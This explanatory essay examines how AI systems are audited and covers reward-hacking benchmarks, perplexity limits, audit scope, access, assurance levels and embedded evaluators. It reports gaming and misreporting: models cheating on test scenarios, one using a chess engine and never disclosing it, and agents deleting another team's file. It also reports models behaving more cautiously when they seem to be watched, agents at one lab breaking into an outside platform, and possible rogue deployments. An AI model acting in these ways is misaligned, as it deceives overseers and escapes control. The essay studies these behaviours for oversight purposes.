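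A gap of 62 percentage points is far too large to be luck, but a small gap could be. GPT-6.2 Sol, second among the OpenAI models that Gray Swan lists as its newest, has a rate of 1.1%. If each model had 125 independent runs (25 scenarios, five times each), a single cheat would give a rate of 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 4.4%. Gray Swan must have used a different number of runs for at least some scenarios, because 1.1% is not a whole number of runs out of 125. But the true interval would have to be much narrower to show which of these two models cheats less.

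A score's unit is also easy to misreport. Gray Swan's figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal writes that Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of scenarios, which is impossible because one scenario out of 25 is already 4%. An average of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24.

A score also depends on what the benchmark counts. Gray Swan includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. That is harmful, but it is a different fault from forging a test result, and a company might need a different safeguard for each.

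The wording of a task can change the measured rate of a behaviour from 100% to 0%. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra that the test would measure its ability to play chess, and made a chess engine available. Astra used the engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it in its final output. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what one can work out by one's own reasoning, and Astra used the engine in none of five games. Five games are enough to show that the definition made a difference, but too few to show that the behaviour had gone, because a true rate as high as 45% would produce that result one time in 20.

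Hoang concludes that a model trained to use tools could reasonably have read "your ability" as including them. This is a fair defence of using the engine, but a weaker defence of not disclosing it. An auditor who counts instances of cheating should write down beforehand what the instructions prohibit and report concealment separately.

The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends the tracker's results to settings where the stakes are higher. This inference may be right, but the ranking can't establish it. That would require testing the same models on low-stakes and high-stakes tasks and finding that the ones that cheat on the first also cheat on the second. A bank might give its agent much clearer instructions than a test does, which would reduce cheating, or much harder goals, which might increase it. The reverse inference, that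 a model with a low cheating rate can safely handle payments, is more dangerous because someone might act on it.

The tracker's results don't support even a ranking by company. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, but Google's range from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. AISI likewise found no clear relationship between capability and attempts to cheat, and suspects that the details of training matter more. The tracker does support choosing between particular models when the gap is wide and the work is much like its scenarios. It also gives a buyer good reason to ask Google what changed between two of its models.

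### Perplexity as a limit on capability

The other current dispute is about perplexity, a measure that no one can saturate as models saturated MMLU. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using it to set limits on AI capability in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people.

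Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a vast body of writing. Take *N* tokens that the model has not seen, and let *pᵢ* be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

> loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*)
>
> perplexity = e^loss

A model that always assigns the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, the same as picking at random from four options. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

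The measure costs little to run, needs no human graders and changes smoothly from one model to the next. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, accepts that it has tracked progress remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete. It can also reveal a change early. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. This means perplexity went from falling 2% a year to falling 14% a year.

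Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models.

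| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly equal to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Roughly equal to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly equal to GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Kaplan also expects such a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of giving models aims their developers did not intend.

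The remaining drawback is that developers could easily game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose a developer picks one in every hundred tokens, all of them easy to predict, and trains the model to give them a probability of one in a million. The loss rises by about ln(1,000,000)/100, or 0.138. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms and average over tokens, this trick would hide more than ten months of progress at the 2026 pace, or six years at the earlier one. An auditor could spot it immediately from the loss on each token, but not from the average alone.

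Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because it at least sets a concrete number. They also list four problems that Pachocki acknowledges: comparing laboratories is difficult, a perplexity figure does not correspond to a specific danger, it misses progress outside pretraining, and no one knows how low perplexity can go.

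Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same of the leading closed models, but if it holds for them, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That is a large gap for a safety limit, though it also means that perplexity captures a good part of what makes models more capable.

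Outsiders can't fully check either side's evidence. OpenAI measured perplexity on its own private code. Kaplan's capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation that created the index, explains that this version uses mostly internal benchmarks and isn't directly comparable with the public one. A common limit would need a common text, held by someone other than the developers, and rules for dividing it into tokens.

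On present evidence, perplexity would work better as a warning than as a pass mark. A sudden fall in loss is a good reason to test a new model more thoroughly, but a loss above the limit doesn't justify testing it less, as o3 shows. Kaplan would track perplexity alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how far AI is speeding up AI research.

### Shared tests and private ones

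Without shared benchmarks, an auditor would have to rely on tests chosen for the occasion, which is often worse. Suppose a company runs ten different tests, each with a 30% chance of a flattering result by luck. The chance of at least one flattering result is 97%, and the company can publish that one. A fixed public test removes the choice of which test to report. It also lets buyers compare products from different companies, and the work of writing good questions doesn't have to be repeated for each model. Gray Swan, for example, has used its test of biological safeguards on 54 models. It has committed to testing each new release and publishing every result, which protects against selective reporting better than a company's own report usually does.

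Public questions leak into training data, so Gray Swan keeps its questions private, but this also prevents outsiders from examining them. Researchers found errors in half of the airline tasks in τ-Bench only because they had the tasks and the transcripts. A private benchmark therefore needs an outside reviewer who is allowed to read the questions. The benchmark may also gradually lose its secrecy, because a company that runs the model on its own servers receives every question the tester sends.

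Changing the test regularly limits both leaks and rehearsed answers. In a contest that Gray Swan ran with AISI in spring 2025, people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, and 62,000 of them, or about 3.4%, succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). The organisers released the 44 target behaviours in four waves, so nobody could prepare for all of them at the start. In the November 2026 contest, between 0.3% and 11.4% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Nobody can tell from these figures whether models became safer between the two contests, because both the models and the attackers had changed. Keeping some old tasks in each new round would allow a comparison, but those tasks might leak.

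An auditor who designs a test for one customer can match the tasks to the customer's work and test the system the customer will use, both of which a general benchmark does poorly. If a bank plans to let an agent handle refunds, the auditor can write tasks from the bank's own procedures and run them with the bank's instructions, tools and permissions. The auditor can also add traps like Efroni's to see whether the agent exceeds its authority. But the score means little to another bank, and a lenient auditor can write easy tasks.

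An auditor who compares public and private scores still has to explain any gap. If a model scores 90% on a public benchmark and 60% on the auditor's private version, the company may have trained on the public questions, or the private ones may simply be harder. To find out, the auditor can give both tests to a few older models whose training ended before the public benchmark appeared, so they can't have learned its answers. If the older models also score 30 points lower on the private version, the private questions are harder. If they score about the same on both, the new model probably scored much higher on the public benchmark because it had already seen answers to it.

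## What should an auditor examine, how deeply and how often?

Even a well-designed test covers only what the auditor chose to examine. For example, an auditor who tests a bank's refund agent may learn nothing about the clerk who can overrule it. Auditors can choose from four main objects.

| Object | What an audit can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | What one version of the model can do | The tools, filters and instructions around it |
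| Deployed system | How a product behaves as one customer has set it up | The people who act on its output |
| Decision process | How people fare from the first step to the last | The vendor's other products and customers |
| Company | Whether a developer controls risk across all its work | How a particular customer uses the product |

### An even total in Barcelona

The choice of what to examine mattered in an August 2026 audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. When an employer sends the agency a vacancy, an analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords, searches the commercial platform TalentClue, reviews the resulting profiles and sends the employer a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) divides this process into seven stages. The audit used about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with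 one vacancy.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. In New York's terms, the impact ratio for women would be about 0.93. Following candidates through the process revealed five disparities that this comparison had missed:

- For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.79.
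- For full-time jobs they shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men, a ratio of 0.76. Women had no disadvantage in part-time jobs.
- Among people aged 46 to 55, they shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men.
- The vacancies matched to women had a minimum salary €1,147 lower on average, and women were matched to lower-paying vacancies in 15 of 20 sectors.
- Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce.

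An auditor could have found the three gaps in shortlisting by breaking down that stage's results more finely. Finding the other two problems would have required a wider audit, because the salary gap only shows up in data from the matching stage, and only a comparison with people outside the system shows that older people are missing.

Galdón-Clavell writes that the kind of audit New York requires would have found the system non-discriminatory. This slightly overstates the case, because New York's law doesn't require a verdict and covers the tool's selection rates rather than who registered and who was hired. But none of the five disparities would have appeared in the table the law requires, which has no rows for pay, hours or age.

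The audit shows that outcomes differed but not why. The data contained nothing about qualifications or experience, and 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender. Nobody had recorded which keywords the analysts chose, or whether they used the platform's filters for sex and age. Even the agency did not know TalentClue's matching method, which was secret. Data cleaning may explain the absence of older people. The reassuring total is also uncertain, because the agency does not systematically collect what happens after it sends a shortlist. Since one person can appear in many records, the significance tests probably treat the records as more independent than they are. Galdón-Clavell's own firm, Eticas.ai, carried out the audit.

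These gaps in the records are useful findings. The agency could start logging keywords and filters at little cost, and an auditor who examined only TalentClue's software would not have discovered that the agency needed to.

### Four ways to be right about the wrong thing

A frontier developer has more parts, and they change faster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for wrongly treating a finding about one part as a conclusion about the whole. It describes four such errors, and an auditor can make any of them even if every sentence they write is true.

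A developer runs many systems at once, including public products, special versions for large customers, unreleased research models and internal tools with wide permissions. An auditor can correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled and miss a much riskier internal tool. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes a recent case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. They could not have caught the problem behind the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

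Configuration drift happens when a company changes something around the model after the audit. Suppose an auditor tests a customer service agent that can read accounts but not alter them, and a week later the company lets it issue refunds. The model is the same, but the audit report no longer accurately describes the product. Changing a filter's threshold or sending some users to a different model can also make the report outdated.

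A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts seems safe on its own. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and a separate filter blocks 99% of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, one harmful request in 10,000 succeeds. If both fail on the same cleverly disguised requests, one in 100 succeeds. An auditor who tests the model and the filter separately gets the same two scores in either case. Testing the model alone can also overstate the risk, because a model with dangerous abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

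The last error concerns security. A company may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and monitoring but keep the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) on poorly guarded internal servers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier developers.

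They conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the most important object and examine its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. This makes sense for theft and for risks from internal use, which no product test can cover. It is less useful to a buyer. A thorough audit of the company behind TalentClue would not have revealed what Barcelona's analysts typed into the search box. A bank choosing a refund agent needs to know about that agent in the bank's own configuration, as well as whether the developer is careful in general. Auditors should state what they are assuming about any parts they did not examine.

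### What the auditor can see

Auditors describe access to an AI model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on how much of its inner workings they can see. They may also get access to the organisation around it.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Show that a failure exists |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer | Notice near misses and signs that the model is underperforming |
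| White-box | The weights and the model's internal activity | Search systematically for failures, or retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities |
| Documents | Training logs, test results, incident reports, records of decisions | Compare what the company did with what it says it did |
| Interviews | Conversations with staff | Learn how people make decisions in practice |

In 2024 Stephen Casper, later one of Brundage's co-authors, and other researchers argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. According to Galdón-Clavell's summary, they said auditors need both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access to information about development, deployment and the organisation.

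White-box access makes a clean result more convincing because the auditor depends less on happening to try the right prompt. With the model's weights, the auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer. The auditor can also train the model briefly on harmful examples. If a dangerous ability returns after very little training, the developer had suppressed it rather than removed it, and someone who stole the weights could restore it just as easily.

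Auditors can answer some deep questions without access to a model's weights. For example, a developer can let them query a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, which shows what might happen if those safeguards failed. Weights alone would not have explained the disparities in Barcelona's shortlists. The auditor had the agency's records but not the platform's internal logic, so it could measure the disparities but not find out which stage caused them.

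Developers generally want to provide less. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. It reasonably adds that the amount should depend on the task. An assessor who repeats a developer's test needs a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, while one looking for unknown failures needs more hands-on access. But the developer usually decides what is necessary. Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to settle disputes over access quickly. They say that if a company still refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

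Documents are of limited use to auditors without people to explain them. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor given a million documents can do no more than an auditor given none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," Chiodo said.

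An auditor who works inside a company and uses a staff account may see slightly better behaviour from a model than the public does. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it does not appear to expect a check. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use will not reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor would do best to combine sampling with deliberate tests.

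Deep access also creates a security risk, because someone could steal the weights from an auditor who has them. Companies can reduce this risk by having auditors work on site or on monitored computers. They can also use a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor where the auditor can run tests without seeing the weights and without the developer seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

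### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which helps readers tell a three-week test from a three-year inspection. The level reflects confidence in the audit's conclusions, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. They call the cost estimates below very uncertain, and the last column gives their forecasts from January 2026.

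| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, safety documents, records of computer use, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
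| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests, try briefly to break the safeguards, read what the company gives them and interview a few key people. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring contradictions between policies and documents. They will probably miss abilities that take skill to draw out, and they cannot detect deliberate concealment because they take most of the company's statements on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably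 help with novel cyberattacks.

AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and compare records of release decisions with the written policy. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. If a company has cherry-picked five of the 50 tests it reports, auditors who repeat ten at random have a 69% chance of including at least one of the five, provided the company cannot predict which ten they will choose. If these checks reveal no problems, the auditors could conclude that they had reproduced the company's results and that it had followed its own release procedure. They could still miss problems outside the sample or a sustained effort to hide something.

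AAL-3 auditors try to rule out most concealment, partly through compute accounting, which means tracing what the company's chips were used for. A company with 100,000 chips has 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month. If the auditors account for 97% of them, the remaining 90,000 chip-days would be enough to run 9,000 chips for ten days, possibly on an undisclosed model. The auditors therefore have to set the permitted gap by the size of the training run they want to detect, rather than as a percentage of the total. With good enough accounts, they could conclude that no hidden run exceeded an agreed size, provided the monitoring equipment was sound.

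An AAL-4 audit is meant to work even if a well-funded company is determined to cheat. Auditors check the hardware for tampering, arrive unannounced and offer rewards to whistleblowers, and several teams verify the results separately. Brundage and colleagues envision using such audits to check, for example, whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety. A completely new method of evasion could still succeed.

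The scheme's most valuable feature is its distinction between mistakes and deception. Auditors at AAL-1 assume that the company is honest, so a favourable report is not evidence of honesty, though readers can easily take it as such. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

Each level combines duration, access, methods and independence, but a real audit may be strong on one and weak on another. The levels are also untested. Someone could test them by planting known faults in a company's records and systems and counting how many an audit at each level found. For now, an auditor should publish the details behind a level as well as its number.

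### What auditors have reached since January 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice in AI. One of the first examples, they wrote, was a review by the independent evaluator METR of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Most outside evaluators at the time had the same access as ordinary users.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than particular releases, which reduces portfolio blindness. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission,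 but could not make them highly robust.

The pilot's assessment window was only four weeks. METR discloses that a company could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also acknowledges that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, to keep good relations with the companies.

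*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks between August and October studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

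The private evidence also allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The work at Anthropic comes close to the table's description of AAL-2 on duration, documents and interviews, but it covered only one type of risk and METR had restricted access to models. The forecast of early to mid-2026 was therefore slightly optimistic.

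Both Anthropic and OpenAI have now let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes six researchers with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

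In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their own alignment or the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

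None of these arrangements reaches AAL-3, which would give auditors several years and the authority to examine anything that concerned them. But a narrow assignment can still be good if the public knows its limits. Apollo Research set the condition that it could publicly explain the limits on its work, and every embedded evaluator should ask for the same right.

### How long a conclusion lasts

An audit's conclusion can be correct when the auditor signs it and wrong a month later. In Barcelona the gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Part of the drop occurred because the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, and halving both rates also halves the gap between them. That alone would have left a gap of more than three points, so the two rates also moved closer in relative terms. Assuming equal numbers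 of men and women, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have flagged the agency in the first year and passed it in the last, although Galdón-Clavell found no record of anyone retraining the model or deliberately intervening.

Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of review to the speed of change.

| What the auditor reviews | How it changes | When to review it |
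|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, general security | Slowly | Once or twice a year |
| Training runs, releases, serious incidents | At identifiable moments | When each one happens |
| The product's behaviour, settings and users | Constantly | Continuously, with software |

A fault that can begin at any time of year will last six months on average before an annual audit finds it, even if that audit is certain to detect it. Quarterly audits reduce the average to about six weeks. A review triggered by a new release can find a fault immediately, but only if the company reports the release and the fault came with it. The drift in Barcelona did not come with a new release, so it would not have triggered a review.

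Continuous monitoring fills this gap for anything that software can measure, but it also produces false alarms. A monitor that compares one measurement with its normal range every day, at the conventional 5% significance level, will raise about 18 false alarms a year, and staff may start ignoring them. The auditor can reduce false alarms by requiring a larger deviation, or one that lasts several days, but will then notice real changes later. The slower reviews remain necessary because no such monitor would detect a safety team losing its influence over release decisions.

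Monitoring also needs the right data. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but Galdón-Clavell points out that in hiring, the organisation using the system holds much of the relevant data. Barcelona Activa could have calculated its shortlisting rates every month without knowing anything about TalentClue's internal logic.

The simplest way to limit how long an audit's conclusion stands is to give it a fixed expiry date. An employer covered by New York's hiring law, for example, needs an audit from the past year. But a date alone is a poor guide, because a vendor may rebuild its software the day after the audit or leave it untouched for three years. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the product. If one of these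 changed materially, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level until it was reviewed. For the refund agent, the auditor might write that the findings apply to one named version, with refunds limited to $100 and a clerk approving anything larger. The bank would then know that raising the limit to $500 required a new review.

Deciding which changes are material is hard, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed rule for AI. Auditors will never finish if every change counts, but if only large ones count, a company can make a large change through a series of small updates. Suppose a conclusion lapses when the rate of harmful answers rises by two percentage points. Ten updates that each add 1.9 points would raise the rate by 19 points without triggering a review if the company compares each version with the one before. Comparing each new version with the one the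 auditor examined prevents this and takes no extra work.

### Cost, scarce auditors and secrecy

An AAL-2 audit at $1 million is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. At $200 million a year, either company's share would pay for 200 audits at that price. (Whether developers should be paying their own auditors is a separate problem.)

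The same depth would be excessive for most users of AI. If an employer hires 200 people a year, even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would add $1,500 to the cost of each hire. Employers can get much of the benefit by keeping good records and having an outsider check a sample. For developers, too, the Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, instead of repeating every test. This saves money, but an auditor should also add some tests at random so that the company can't predict which results will go unchecked.

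Even with enough money, qualified auditors will be scarce at first. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for each role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists from other organisations, and let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks without leading the audit. This is a sensible way to begin, but in a small field the same auditor may work for several companies. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if its methods have a blind spot, both companies' audits will probably share it.

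Long, close access can also weaken an auditor's judgement. Chiodo describes auditors who get a desk and a badge, have Friday drinks with the staff and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Keeping auditors outside would avoid this but bring back the abstraction errors. Companies could instead rotate the embedded auditors and have colleagues who have never worked on site review their conclusions.

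Secrecy is the strongest of these objections. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. When a committee of the UK Parliament asked about the redactions, Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the full report or the missing information. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

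Anthropic's reason for withholding details is serious, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research could increase the danger that METR was assessing. But outsiders must now trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, because METR has less reason to flatter the company, but a smaller one than readers might expect from the phrase "independent assessment". The redaction rules gave outsiders some protection, because they allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

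### Should one organisation gather the facts and judge them?

METR collected the evidence at Anthropic, decided how to analyse it and announced what it meant. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. An acceleration of 1.1 times would be unremarkable, while 2.9 would be alarming, so whoever chooses the analysis strongly influences the conclusion. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

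In financial auditing, long-established accounting rules limit auditors' discretion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI is ready for the same approach. The science of loss-of-control risk is young, there are no settled ways to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, because outside researchers cannot work out a better rule for the next case if they cannot see why an auditor found a risk acceptable.

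One remedy is to have one organisation collect the evidence and another judge it. The judges would then have no stake in defending the investigators' methods, and several panels could consider the same evidence. But gathering evidence also requires judgement. An investigator who notices a strange result knows which question to ask next, while a panel reading a finished file may not realise that anything is missing. A strict division would also need a second set of experts, and the field is already short of them.

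It seems better to let one team investigate and give its own opinion, while requiring it to record the facts separately so that others can reach a different conclusion. METR's report on the four companies partly does this by setting out six key facts before assessing the risk. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted report and could inspect the audit. It could recalculate Anthropic's acceleration from the original data and decide whether 1.1, 1.4 or 2.9 was the most reasonable figure.

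## How specific are the standards auditors must apply?

Even if an oversight body agreed that Anthropic's progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.4, it would need a criterion for deciding whether that was too fast. The criterion could be a precise rule, such as "a clerk must approve every refund above $100", or an open standard, such as "the bank must keep adequate control over refunds". The rule settles in advance what counts as compliance, so an auditor can check it by searching the bank's records for refunds above $100 that lack an approval. The standard states only an aim, so the auditor must first decide what "adequate" means.

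Two auditors who apply the same rule should get the same result, so readers can compare companies. But a company can obey a rule and still defeat its purpose, as when the bank's agent stays within a $100 limit by splitting a $500 refund into five payments. A rule can also become outdated, since $100 may be the wrong limit once the agent gets better or worse at its job. The open standard covers the split refund and other ways around the rule, but it lets the company or its auditor decide what meets it.

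Lawmakers work out the details of a rule once, while auditors must work out how to apply a standard at every audit. New York's hiring law covers any employer in the city that uses an automated hiring tool, so a fixed formula saves a great deal of effort. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a regulator could feasibly have experts judge each one. Lawmakers may also not know enough to write good rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that people disagree about which AI risks are most important and how they might arise.

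### Keeping a promise and being safe

An auditor can judge a company against its own promises or against someone else's requirements. Suppose one developer promises to test its models for biological risks before each release, and does so. Another promises to test for ten kinds of risk but tests for only nine. An auditor who checks only whether each kept its promises will pass the first developer and criticise the second, which did far more testing. Companies that expect this kind of audit have a reason to promise little, or to word their promises so vaguely that no evidence could show they broke them.

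Auditing whether a developer keeps its promises is still useful, because otherwise the public has to take the developer's word for it. The auditor doesn't have to settle what makes a model safe, and a broken promise is embarrassing and hard for a company to dismiss as a difference of opinion. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, has proposed third-party compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework.

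A government can make up for weak promises in a company's framework in two ways. It can set a minimum for what the framework must contain and have auditors check that the company follows the framework. Or it can ask auditors whether the company's precautions are good enough, whatever the framework contains. That question matters most to the public and gives auditors the most discretion.

### What the current laws and agreements specify

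*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that lawmakers in Europe and several US states have converged on requiring frontier developers to write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), and assess and reduce their models' risks. Lawmakers agree much less on which models and harms to cover.

| Instrument | Status | Models or companies covered | Harms covered |
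|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Act passed in 2024; code is voluntary | Full duties from 10²⁵ training operations, or below that if the EU's AI Office designates the model | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, violations of rights |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | Main duties above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
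| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted 2026 | Frontier developers | As in California |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced 23 July 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for bigger spenders | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | Six companies | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, unintended hacking |

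(CSIS gives January 2027 as the starting date for SB 53, but that is when New York's law takes effect.)

The instruments differ most on whether an outsider must check the developer's work.

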